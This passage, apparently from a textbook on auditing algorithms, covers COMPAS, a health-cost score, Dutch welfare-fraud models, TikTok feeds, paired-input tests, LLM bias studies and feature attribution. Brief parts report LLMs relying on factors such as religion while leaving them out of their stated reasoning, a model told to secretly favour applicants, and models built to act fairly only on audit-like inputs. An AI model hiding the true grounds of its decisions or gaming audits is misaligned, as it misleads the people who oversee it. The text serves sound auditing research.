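In ProPublica's data b was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so the first term is 1.06 for one group and 0.65 for the other. Even with equal v and m, the false positive rates would differ. (Both values of b are probably too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how the reporters built their two-year files, which left too many reoffenders in them.)

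The gap in error rates is real and matters to the people it harms, but it is poor evidence about which factors the score relies on. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) illustrated this in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* with a rule that predicts an arrest for anyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, because the Black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33. COMPAS had a gap about twice as large. The rule shows only that such a gap can arise without race as an input.

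Rudin and colleagues objected to how the regression handles age. It sorts people into three age groups, so it treats a man of 26 and a man of 44 as the same age. They wanted to know how COMPAS itself treats age, but they couldn't find out with another regression because they lacked many of COMPAS's inputs, and any missing input that correlates with age would distort the result.

They worked around the missing inputs by looking at the lowest scores. According to Northpointe's guide, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score, and every other factor can only add to it. The lowest possible score at any age should therefore belong to someone with no criminal record, whose current arrest is his first, and who has no other factors that add to his score. If the data include such a person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the contribution of age alone, whatever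 the missing inputs are.

The edge turned out to be bent, although the guide's formula lowers the score by the same amount for each extra year and so should produce a straight line. Each year lowers the general score by about 0.056 points up to age 33, 0.033 up to about 50 and 0.021 after that. The violence score falls much faster among the very young, by 0.205 points a year up to about 22. A 25-year-old's general score is nearly 0.9 points higher than that of a 45-year-old with the same record, and ProPublica's regression could not represent that difference. If Black defendants were younger within each age group as well as overall, the coefficient for race would have included some of the effect of age, as in the example of the score that flags everyone under 22.

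Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the age curve from each general score and used criminal history, with and without race, to predict the remainder. Adding race lowered the typical error of their best model from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

The hypothesis is reasonable, but the records can't confirm it. Race slightly improved the predictions in all eight comparisons the researchers ran, across two scores and four kinds of model. They also had no answers for two of the scales that feed the scores, one with 12 questions on work and education and one with 10 on drug use, and they expected both to correlate with race. A good prediction of the scores, with or without race, doesn't prove whether the real formula uses racial proxies. The researchers made this point against ProPublica about predictions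 that used race.

Another of their results shows how easily mismatched records can mislead researchers about a system. COMPAS seemed to depend surprisingly little on criminal history, but Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and Northpointe's researchers replied that the score counts arrests. When Rudin and colleagues redid the analysis with arrests in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the dependence on criminal history became somewhat clearer. Outsiders still could not explain some defendants' scores. One man had 22 arrests on record and the lowest possible score for violence. Somebody may have typed his details in wrongly, in which case the system received different inputs from those in the public file.

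The two sides also disagreed about how many inputs COMPAS uses. Many researchers had written that it uses 137, the number of questions in its questionnaire. equivant said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that it uses six, and that most of the other questions assess what help a person needs. Rudin and colleagues accepted in their rejoinder that the violence score uses at most 26 of the questions. Northpointe described the straight-line formula in its guide as informal, which suggests that the actual formula is not a straight line. The company also says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to the variables and the scoring logic. If so, an agency could calculate directly what outsiders have spent years inferring.

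### A health score that predicted cost

A complete list of the factors a model uses can still miss the cause of a disparity. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The score did not use race. The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, including the inputs, the scores, and later costs and diagnoses.

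"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared the number of chronic illnesses in Black and white patients to whom an algorithm had given the same risk score. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for a programme of extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

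This happened because the model's builders wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict the cost of care. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked only those predictions would have approved the model. An auditor who changed the race on a patient's file would have seen no effect.

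Obermeyer and colleagues could tell the difference because they had a measure of health separate from the quantity the model predicted. They also trained new models on the same patients. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and about 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This is unusually direct evidence that the choice of target mattered, and few outsiders have the records to produce it. COMPAS raises a similar worry because ProPublica could only count new arrests, and police may arrest people of different races at different rates for the same conduct.

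### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and tried harder than most cities to make it fair. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, excluding gender, nationality and ethnic background, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. In 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents, which the city provided immediately. Lighthouse's article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the eight-month analysis that followed.

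Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records. Lighthouse designed tests, the city ran them, and the reporters got back counts of correct and mistaken decisions. The counts covered eight demographic splits, such as women and men or people under and over 30, in three sets of data, before and after the city tried to correct the model. For the original model, the split by citizenship came out like this:

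| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The same counts imply that caseworkers considered 60% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating and 47% of the Dutch ones. But the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some of the flags counted as correct were mistakes too.

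The city chose to equalise the second measure. It retrained the model with past cases weighted according to the applicant's nationality and the verdict, and most of the gap on the test data disappeared. The city used the new model on live applications from June to August 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but they didn't find problems at a noticeably higher rate, and the city shelved the model in November.

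With these counts, Lighthouse Reports could show that the disparities existed, how large they were and that they had changed direction. The documents ruled out nationality as a direct input, so any gap had to come from the 15 facts the model did use about each applicant. The reporters couldn't tell from the counts which of these facts produced it, because that requires knowing how each one varied between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. They also couldn't examine combined groups, such as foreign mothers, or run a regression. They had to trust the city's arithmetic, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

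In the pilot, the corrected model appeared to treat groups evenly on one set of applications but unevenly on the next. Lighthouse couldn't establish why the disparity changed. A disparity depends on the applicants as well as the model, so it can change even when the model's reliance on every factor stays the same.

### Donated feeds and test accounts

Recommendation feeds are harder to study from records, because each user sees a different feed and the platform holds the logs. Researchers can ask volunteers to donate their data, either by installing a browser extension that saves what appears on the screen or by requesting a copy from the platform. Donated data show what real people saw, but volunteers differ in many ways at once, so the analyst must guess which difference mattered, as ProPublica did with the Obama campaign's emails.

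Researchers can create the users themselves by setting up test accounts. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes 323 experiments with hundreds of accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. The researchers gave the accounts a history of watching Democratic or Republican videos and recorded what TikTok recommended next. The accounts watched about 394,000 videos in total. Republican accounts got about 11.8% more recommendations from their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the opposing side than Republican accounts did.

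This is better evidence than a regression on volunteers, since the researchers decided what each account had watched. It establishes that viewing history affects the feed and that the effect was lopsided, but not that TikTok's model relies on a video's party. The imbalance remained when the researchers adjusted for likes, views, shares, comments and follower numbers, which makes popularity a less likely explanation. But they couldn't see how long other people had watched each video. If viewers tended to finish the Republican videos and skip the Democratic ones, a model that favoured videos people finish could produce the same imbalance without using party.

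## Changing one factor and running the model again

The TikTok researchers chose what their accounts watched, but they couldn't change a video's party while keeping everything else about it the same. An investigator who can run a model on her own inputs can make such changes. In a paired input test, she runs the model on two inputs that differ in only one factor and compares the outputs. One pair with different outputs can prove that the model relies on the factor, but she needs many pairs to find out how often it matters and in which direction. Language models' outputs usually vary somewhat at random, so she also needs statistics to distinguish the factor's effect from chance.

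### From a hypothesis to a test statistic

Suppose an auditor suspects that a bank's language model favours loan applicants from a minority religion. Before she sees any results, she should write down this hypothesis, the sentence she will change and the output she will compare. Otherwise she could try many comparisons and report only the one that best supports her suspicion.

She takes 2,500 applications and writes two versions of each. They are identical except for one sentence, which gives the applicant a minority religion in one version and a majority religion in the other. She runs the model on all 5,000 texts and counts four kinds of pair:

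| | Majority version approved | Majority version refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Minority version approved** | 1,200 | 160 |
| **Minority version refused** | 70 | 1,070 |

The decision stayed the same in 2,270 of the 2,500 pairs and flipped in the other 230, which are called discordant pairs. The model approved only the minority version in 160 of these and only the majority version in 70. Overall, it approved 54.4% of the minority versions and 50.8% of the majority versions, so the effect is 3.6 percentage points, which equals (160 − 70)/2,500.

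Even if religion made no difference, the model's randomness would flip some decisions. But those flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the tosses of a fair coin. In 230 tosses one expects 115 heads, give or take about 7.6, and 160 is almost six times that margin away. McNemar's test turns this reasoning into a formula, with b and c as the numbers of flips in each direction:

(b − c)²/(b + c) = (160 − 70)²/(160 + 70) = 8,100/230 ≈ 35.2

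Chance alone would push this statistic above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and above 35 about three times in a billion.

The 2,270 unchanged pairs don't enter the formula. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, stress that the analysis of matched data must account for the matching. An auditor who treated the two sets of 2,500 texts as unrelated groups would get a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 6.4 points for the effect, while one who accounted for the matching would get 2.4 to 4.8. The version of the test also matters when only a few pairs flip. In one medical example that Fagerland and colleagues discuss, eight of 21 pairs flipped, seven of them the same way. The standard formula gives a p-value (the probability of a result at least this lopsided by luck) of 0.034, and an exact calculation gives 0.070. They recommend a compromise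 called the mid-p test, which gives 0.039.

An auditor who tests many factors needs a stricter significance threshold. If she tries 100 factors that have no effect and accepts any p-value under 0.05, about five of them will seem to matter. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of hypotheses, so with 100 factors each p-value would have to be below 0.0005. The religion result would pass easily, but weaker real effects would fail the stricter test.

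McNemar's test also can't detect a factor that flips decisions equally often in both directions. If religion had flipped 115 decisions each way, the statistic would be zero, although the model might have relied on religion in all 230 cases. To tell such a pattern from randomness, the auditor has to run each input several times and measure how often the model's answer changes when the input doesn't. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tests how language models judge invented start-up founders, uses 216 combinations of name, gender and education and runs each one 25 times.

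This noise estimate is easy to misuse, because the gap between the highest and lowest of several scores is usually larger than the gap between two, even when all the variation is noise. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave language models sets of six profiles that differed only in a name suggesting race and gender. An early draft compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two runs of the same profile. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial disparity, but bell-shaped noise alone would give a ratio of about 2.25. After fixing the comparison, they found only small effects in hiring, and in those cases the white male names scored lowest.

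### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. The city investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports published a test of the system in 2023.

Getting the materials took nearly two years. Lighthouse sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam first released the code that trained the model, the list of variables and some internal evaluations, and eventually the model file. It refused to hand over the training data on privacy grounds and instead sent a web page with charts of each variable. The reporters found the individual records behind the charts, without names or postcodes, in the page's source code. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident. None of the dozens of other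 cities Lighthouse contacted gave it this much access. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers reports that American agencies regularly turn him away by citing trade secrets.

A paired-input test needs only black-box access. Still, having the model file let the reporters run as many tests as they liked, and the leaked records gave them realistic profiles to start from.

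The model contains 500 small decision trees and takes 315 inputs, including age, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. Each tree applies up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person's data and produces a number. The model adds up the numbers and rescales the total to a score between 0 and 1. Lighthouse treated the top tenth of scores in the training data as high risk, following a rule in the city's code.

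The reporters made two comparisons for every variable. They first compared the scores of real groups, such as the men and the women in the records. Then they made two copies of all the records, set everyone's gender to male in one copy and female in the other, and ran the model on both. Because the outputs were scores, they used a paired t-test, which does for numbers what McNemar's test does for yes-or-no decisions. The two comparisons gave noticeably different answers:

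| Factor | Gap between real groups | Gap after switching the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Parents over-represented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7 | 1.09 (for one child) |
| Gender | Women's average score 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Dutch language requirement | People who hadn't passed almost twice as likely to get a high score | More than 1.5 times as likely |

The model relied on parenthood, but most of the gap in scores between parents and other people came from factors that go along with having children, such as having been in a relationship. Being a woman raised the score by almost 0.02, but other differences between the men and women in the records offset about half of that. Lighthouse suggests that women may have had better Dutch, which would have lowered their scores. Someone with only the city's past scores could therefore have overestimated the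 role of parenthood and underestimated that of gender.

Changing a single entry often made no sense. One variable recorded whether someone was a parent and another recorded the number of children, so the reporters had to change both to avoid describing a parent with no children. They found more than 130 such dependencies by reading the code and examining the records. A person's district took up nine entries, and about 20 entries concerned language. When the reporters changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to get a high score as people with good Dutch. As with the redundant factors in Model B, testing the entries one at a time could have made language look less important than it was.

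The effect of one factor also depended on others. Being a woman added 0.018 to the average score of people with children and 0.022 to that of people without. Lighthouse then built whole profiles and found that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high score as a single Dutch man. This is true of the model, but the reporters built the profile partly from traits they already knew raised the score, so the comparison shows how far the traits can add up rather than the typical gap between migrants and natives.

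The city did not release the fraud labels, which recorded who had been found to break the rules. Lighthouse could therefore show that the model scored women higher, but not whether its errors affected women more, or whether women broke the rules as often as men with the same score. The training data were also a poor sample of the city's recipients. Investigators had found violations in about half of the training cases, against about 21% in a random sample, so the reporters' threshold for high risk was probably higher than the one in actual use. Age was the model's most important variable, and changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, but the data included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880.

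Some of the people the reporters invented were unusual, such as someone over 60 with a young child, and the model's scores for them may be fairly arbitrary (importance scores have the same problem). As a partial check, Lighthouse repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones and mostly got similar results. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, so the figures apply only to the version it used in 2020 and 2021. The city accepted the overall findings and told the reporters that its own tests had reached similar conclusions.

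### Letting a machine propose the factors

Lighthouse could test every input because the city's form had a fixed list of them. A language model takes free text as input, and nobody can list all the properties of a letter that might affect the model's answer. In the studies of names, the researchers chose the factors themselves, so they found only the biases they already suspected.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used language models for this step. Their three tasks were deciding whom to interview for a job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university, with between 1,336 and 2,500 inputs per task. For each task, one language model read 30 of the inputs, without seeing any decisions, and proposed factors that might influence a biased judge. For each factor, a second model wrote two versions of an input, one with more of the factor and one with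 less. A third model checked whether the versions differed in other ways, and this check removed 42% of the candidate factors across the tasks. The researchers then ran the remaining pairs through seven models released in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers were looking for factors that the models relied on but usually left out of their chain of thought, the reasoning text that each model wrote before its answer. A factor counted as a finding only if it passed McNemar's test after a Bonferroni correction and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the answer flipped. To save money, the researchers tested in stages, dropping factors that had little chance of reaching significance and ending tests early when the evidence for a factor was already overwhelming.

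They found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for applicants from majority ones, and that it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair, the model treated an applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and a minor one in the other. Someone who read only this model's reasoning would have had little cause to test for religion. A later section discusses whether stated reasons can be trusted.

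In another example from the same model and task, a 55-year-old janitor applied for a loan and reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called the income suspiciously high for a janitor and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. Across the whole test, specifying a minority ethnicity raised approvals by 6.0 points.

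The researchers reported 52 such effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured minorities. They suggested that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, though they had no direct evidence. The hiring task used a single job description, for a software engineer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the preference for women would hold for other occupations. With this method, they also found effects they might not have thought to look for. Three models favoured loan applications in fluent English over ones with grammatical mistakes, and two favoured a formal tone over a casual one.

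Only 35 of the 52 effects (67%) have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, although all 52 had already passed a much stricter test. The results conflict because Arcuschin and colleagues computed the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for two independent groups. As in the worked example, ignoring the matching makes an interval too wide. For religion, the interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, which barely excludes zero, while the paired test gives a p-value below one in a million. The paired test is the right one for this design, so the intervals are weak grounds for dismissing the other 17 effects as noise. However, the intervals leave readers without a good estimate of how large each effect is.

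The effect sizes also deserve some suspicion because, if anything, they may be too large. When researchers keep only results that pass a high bar, they tend to keep those that came out larger by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues call the sizes lower bounds because their strict thresholds suppress borderline effects. Leaving out those effects makes the list of findings too short, but it doesn't mean that the listed effects are underestimates.

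A factor's absence from the list isn't good evidence that it has no effect, either. If a fifth of 1,600 pairs flip, a test of one hypothesis has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.1 points. At a significance threshold of 0.001, about what the correction required here, the effect has to be 4.6 points to have the same chance of being detected. The researchers later rewrote the pairs for nine hiring factors three times and ran them on one model, Gemma 3 12B. The four factors that had counted as findings in the main study moved the model's decisions by about 1.6 points on average. The five that hadn't, which included skill with Microsoft Office and willingness to relocate, moved them by about 2.0.

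Arcuschin and colleagues also instructed a model to secretly favour certain applicants, and their method detected 34 of 40 such preferences. They had taken these preferences from factors the method had already proposed, so the result is reassuring about the testing stage but doesn't measure how many factors the proposing model would miss.

### When one edit changes several things

An auditor can attribute a change in the output only to what differs between the two inputs. That may be a single entry on a form, but a small edit to text can alter several factors at once.

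The standard example is changing a person's name. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that were alike except for the name, and those with typically white names got about 50% more replies than those with typically Black names. Many researchers now run the same test on language models. But *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely signals only one attribute, since it may also suggest class or culture. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, cites evidence that people perceive a name as less strongly racial if it is common among the children of highly educated mothers. So if a model scores a résumé lower when the name changes, it may be responding to race, class, how familiar the name is, or a mixture of these.

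Checking the names beforehand helps only partly. The models in *Fairness Is Not Enough* assigned the names to the intended ethnic groups, so the names did signal ethnicity, but they may have signaled other things too. Morla and colleagues asked for impressions of both race and social status, and found that the impression of status followed the impression of race. They therefore describe their results as responses to everything a name conveys.

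Testing several cues for the same group can show whether a result depends on the cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues meant to signal one group led to different average outcomes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes work by Tonneau and colleagues, covering 14.8 million prompts, in which even the direction of the apparent bias could depend on the cue. A finding that a model "favours Black applicants" may therefore hold when names signal race but not when the prompt states it explicitly. It is safer to report the exact edit than the group it was meant to represent.

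A researcher can also compare edits that share one feature and differ in another. Arcuschin and colleagues had found that the model QwQ-32B preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. The model might have favoured any second language, or it might have inferred something about the applicant's ethnicity. The researchers gave four other models résumés with fluent Spanish, French, German or Mandarin, using 200 pairs for each language. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points in every model. French and German had little effect, and Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. This points towards ethnicity, since a general preference for second languages should have helped French speakers too. But none of the effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so this is only a hint.

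A language model asked to make the edit may also tidy the grammar or shift the tone while it changes the factor. *RATE* (2024) describes a remedy developed for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reward model prefers cheerful answers. She has a language model rewrite a cheerful answer as a gloomy one, then rewrite the gloomy one as cheerful again. She compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites and leaves the original out. Because the language model wrote both texts, any polish it adds to everything it rewrites largely cancels out.

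Double rewriting can't separate factors that the edit changes together. If a name suggests both race and class, rewriting the résumé twice leaves both in the comparison. Instead of editing the text, someone with white-box access can try strengthening or weakening a concept inside the model, which is called steering. But it is no easier to be sure that steering alters only one concept.

### Whether the proxies should change too

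An auditor should sometimes change several factors at once because they would change together in real life, although such edits have so far counted as flaws. Lighthouse did this when it altered the number of children along with parenthood.

Mazhar and Galhotra, in *CAFÉ*, give the example of a lender whose model uses income, credit score, location and commute length. The lender removes the influence of location from the model. An auditor changes the location entry, sees no change in the prediction and passes the model. But if an applicant really moved house, her commute would change and so would her predicted risk.

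CAFÉ tests how changing a factor affects a model's predictions, including through other factors it influences. The auditor first draws a diagram of which factors cause which others. Using data on real people, she then fits a formula that predicts each downstream factor from its causes. For each person, she sets the factor being tested to two different values, recalculates everything downstream each time, and compares the model's two predictions. The recalculation preserves how far the person differs from what the formula predicts. For example, if people in one district typically commute 5 kilometres and an applicant there commutes 8, the auditor keeps that 3-kilometre difference when moving her to a district where 20 is typical, giving her a commute of 23. Income stays fixed if the diagram connects it to location only through a common cause.

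The difference between the two predictions is the factor's total influence. If the auditor changes only the factor itself, as in an ordinary paired input test, the difference is its direct influence. She can also let the change affect the prediction through only one other factor, such as the commute, to measure how much influence passes through it.

Mazhar and Galhotra tried this on American census records. They trained a model to predict income, then retrained it without the column for sex. A test that changed only the sex entry necessarily found no effect on the retrained model. CAFÉ estimated that 94% of the original influence of sex remained, much of it through a column that recorded whether a person was a husband or a wife. The retrained model therefore relies on that column, which is a proxy for sex. On two simulated datasets where the researchers knew the true causes, CAFÉ flagged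 all 120 models that still responded to the factor and none of the 30 that didn't. Direct tests missed every model that had been retrained without the factor's column.

These results depend on the diagram, which the auditor has to supply, so they can differ even for the same model. Loan Model A, for example, uses only income. Suppose the diagram has an arrow from postcode to income, on the theory that moving to a better district leads to a better job. Changing the postcode then changes the income, and the postcode's total influence is positive. If the arrow runs the other way, because income determines where people can afford to live, the total influence is zero. Adler and colleagues' measure, which is based on correlation, gives a large value in both cases.

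Mazhar and Galhotra consider the explicit diagram an advantage because a critic can see the assumption and dispute it. They also advise auditors to include an arrow when in doubt. In their simulations, a wrongly added arrow caused false alarms on 80% to 93% of the models that should have passed, but the graph errors they tried never caused CAFÉ to miss a model that should have failed. The advice is sensible for someone checking that a company has removed a factor, but less so for a journalist, who would be publishing the false alarms. And if the diagram leaves out the only route by which a factor reaches the output, the method will miss that factor's influence.

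In Rotterdam, parents were over-represented by a factor of almost 1.7 among real recipients, and by 1.09 when the reporters changed only parenthood and the number of children. Some of the difference may come from consequences of having children, such as money trouble, and some from traits that parents happen to share. Lighthouse would have needed a causal diagram to separate the two.

Even a diagram wouldn't be enough for text. An auditor who wants to change an applicant's gender in a résumé will change the name and pronouns, but she also has to decide whether to change references to a women's football team, a year's gap after a child's birth or a degree from a women's college. Mazhar and Galhotra say that adapting their method to text "remains open", because somebody has to specify which details the edit should change.

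## Scoring the importance of every input

To test Rotterdam's model, Lighthouse had to decide for each factor what to change and by how much. Attribution methods instead cover every input at once and return a list of attribution scores, which are meant to measure each input's share in an output. An applicant might learn that her income contributed 0.5 to her approval and her postcode nothing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) report in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that researchers have used such scores in clinical trials, intensive-care alarms and cancer diagnosis. Different methods return lists that look much the same, but they calculate the scores differently, and what anyone can conclude from a score of 0.5 or 0 depends on the method.

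### Shuffling one column

Permutation importance describes a whole model rather than a single decision. An analyst measures the model's error on a set of records for which she knows the right answers. She then shuffles one column, so that each person gets somebody else's income, for example, and measures the error again:

importance of a factor = error after shuffling its column − error before

The "model reliance" ratio mentioned earlier divides the two errors instead of subtracting them.

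Suppose we treat each loan model's decisions on the original records as the right answers, so that its error starts at zero. As noted earlier, random incomes reverse half of Model A's decisions, so shuffling income raises its error to 50%. Shuffling postcodes leaves it at zero. In Model B, which approves on either factor, the postcode matters only for the 50 applicants in 100 with low incomes. Shuffling postcodes reverses the decision for half of those applicants, which raises the error to 25%, and shuffling income has the same effect. These scores measure how much a model's accuracy depends on having the right values in a column, but not which way the factor pushes a decision.

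Shuffling also creates made-up applicants, and it raises the number whose income and postcode don't match from 10 in 100 to about 50. With more columns, some of these applicants will be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience. As with Lighthouse's invented people, the model's output for them may be fairly arbitrary, but it counts towards the score as much as any other output.

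One remedy is to shuffle incomes only among people with the same postcode. The number of mismatched applicants then stays at 10 in 100, but the importance of income in Model A falls from 50% to 18%, because most people swap with someone who has the same income. The restricted shuffle measures what income adds when the postcode is already known. The ordinary shuffle is better for finding out what a model relies on, provided the analyst checks that the effect doesn't come mainly from absurd records.

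Absurd records also let a dishonest owner hide an unfair model. He could build it to recognise these records and behave fairly only on them, so that an analyst who tests it mostly on invented people finds nothing wrong. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Slack and others showing that two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, can be manipulated this way.

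### Dividing up one decision

Most attribution methods explain one output at a time, such as Model B's approval of the applicant with a high income and a high postcode. The simplest method removes one factor at a time by replacing it with a reference value, or baseline. Here the baseline is a low income and a low postcode. The two factors are redundant for this applicant, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0. These scores are correct, but they show only that lowering either factor alone would not change the decision.

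Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the winnings of a team among its players, handle redundant factors differently. The analyst starts from the baseline, adds the applicant's real values one at a time, and notes how much each one changes the output. She does this for every possible order and averages:

φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all M! orders

M is the number of factors, S is the set of factors that come before factor i in a given order, and v(S) is the model's output when it has the applicant's real values only for the factors in S. Model B's two factors, income and postcode, can be added in two orders. In either order, the first factor changes a refusal into an approval and scores 1, while the second adds nothing and scores 0. Each factor's average score is therefore one half.

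The two halves add up to 1, the full difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output for the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness, and it makes Shapley values attractive to people who want to account for the whole output. But each half is an input's share of the credit and doesn't predict the effect of changing that input alone. Lowering only this applicant's income, for example, would not change the output.

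The number of orders grows very fast as factors are added. Even when the analyst groups orders that share the same set S, 30 factors produce over a billion sets. The usual software, SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, therefore estimates the values from a sample.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of one input. The analyst generates many variations x′ of the applicant, runs the model f on them, and looks for the coefficients β and constant b that make this quantity smallest:

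average of (f(x′) − b − β·x′)² + λ‖β‖²

The last term penalizes large coefficients. The scores are the coefficients of the straight-line formula that best approximates the model among similar applicants.

The analyst chooses how similar the variations are to the original applicant. Suppose she varies the high–high applicant by switching each factor to low with a probability of 10%, and leaves out the last term. In Model B, income makes a difference only when the postcode has switched to low, which happens in 10% of the variations, so income gets a coefficient of 0.1. If she switches each factor half the time, income's coefficient is 0.5. In both cases the postcode gets the same score as income. The scores are higher in the second case only because she used a larger neighbourhood.

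### Following the slope

The methods so far need only black-box access. With white-box access, an analyst can also compute the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input:

gradient score of input i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how quickly the model's output changes as each input changes very slightly. For a picture, this gives one value per pixel, and the analyst can display these values as an image called a gradient map or saliency map.

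Yes-or-no models have no useful slope, so we let income i and postcode p run from 0 (low) to 1 (high) and replace Model B with the smooth formula f = i + p − ip, which agrees with it for all four types of applicant. The slope for income is 1 − p, which is zero when the postcode is high, and the slope for the postcode is 1 − i, which is zero when income is high. The gradient method therefore scores both factors zero for an applicant who is high on both. Removing one factor gave zeros for much the same reason, because the output is already at its maximum. Some analysts multiply each slope by the value of the input, but both scores are still zero.

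Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline x̄ to the input:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In the smooth version of Model B, income and postcode rise together from a baseline where both are low. At a fraction α of the way along, the slope for income is 1 − α. This slope falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages one half, so each factor again gets one half. Like Shapley values, these scores divide the whole difference in output between the input and the baseline.

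When the baseline is a black image, the factor in front of the integral, xᵢ − x̄ᵢ, is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels score zero however strongly the model responds to them.

### An input the model never uses

A baseline of low income and low postcode is fairly arbitrary. SHAP usually fills in the missing factors with values from a population instead, so v(S) becomes an average over many people. There are two ways to do this, and they give different answers for Model A.

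Model A approves the high–high applicant because of her income. It approves half of the population, so with nothing known v = 0.5. With both factors known, or income alone, v = 1. That leaves the case where only the postcode is known. If the analyst draws incomes from the whole population, half of them are high and v = 0.5. If she draws them only from people who also live in high postcodes, 90% are high and v = 0.9. Averaging over the two orders gives:

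| Missing values drawn from | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.50 | ½[(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0 |
| People with the same known values | ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.30 | ½[(0.9 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.20 |

Researchers call the values in the upper row interventional and those in the lower row observational. The postcode's observational value is two-fifths of the total, although Model A never uses the postcode.

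Sundararajan and Najmi considered this a defect and proposed a rule, the Dummy axiom, under which an input that can never change the output must score zero. Frye and others replied that interventional values have their own defect, because breaking the link between factors means running the model on people who couldn't exist. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each version suits a different purpose, since interventional values are true to the model while observational values reflect how factors go together in the world.

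Researchers illustrated the difference between interventional and observational scores with health records of 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero, but observational scoring gave it some of the credit and reduced the credit for the other factors, because heavier people tend to have larger waists.

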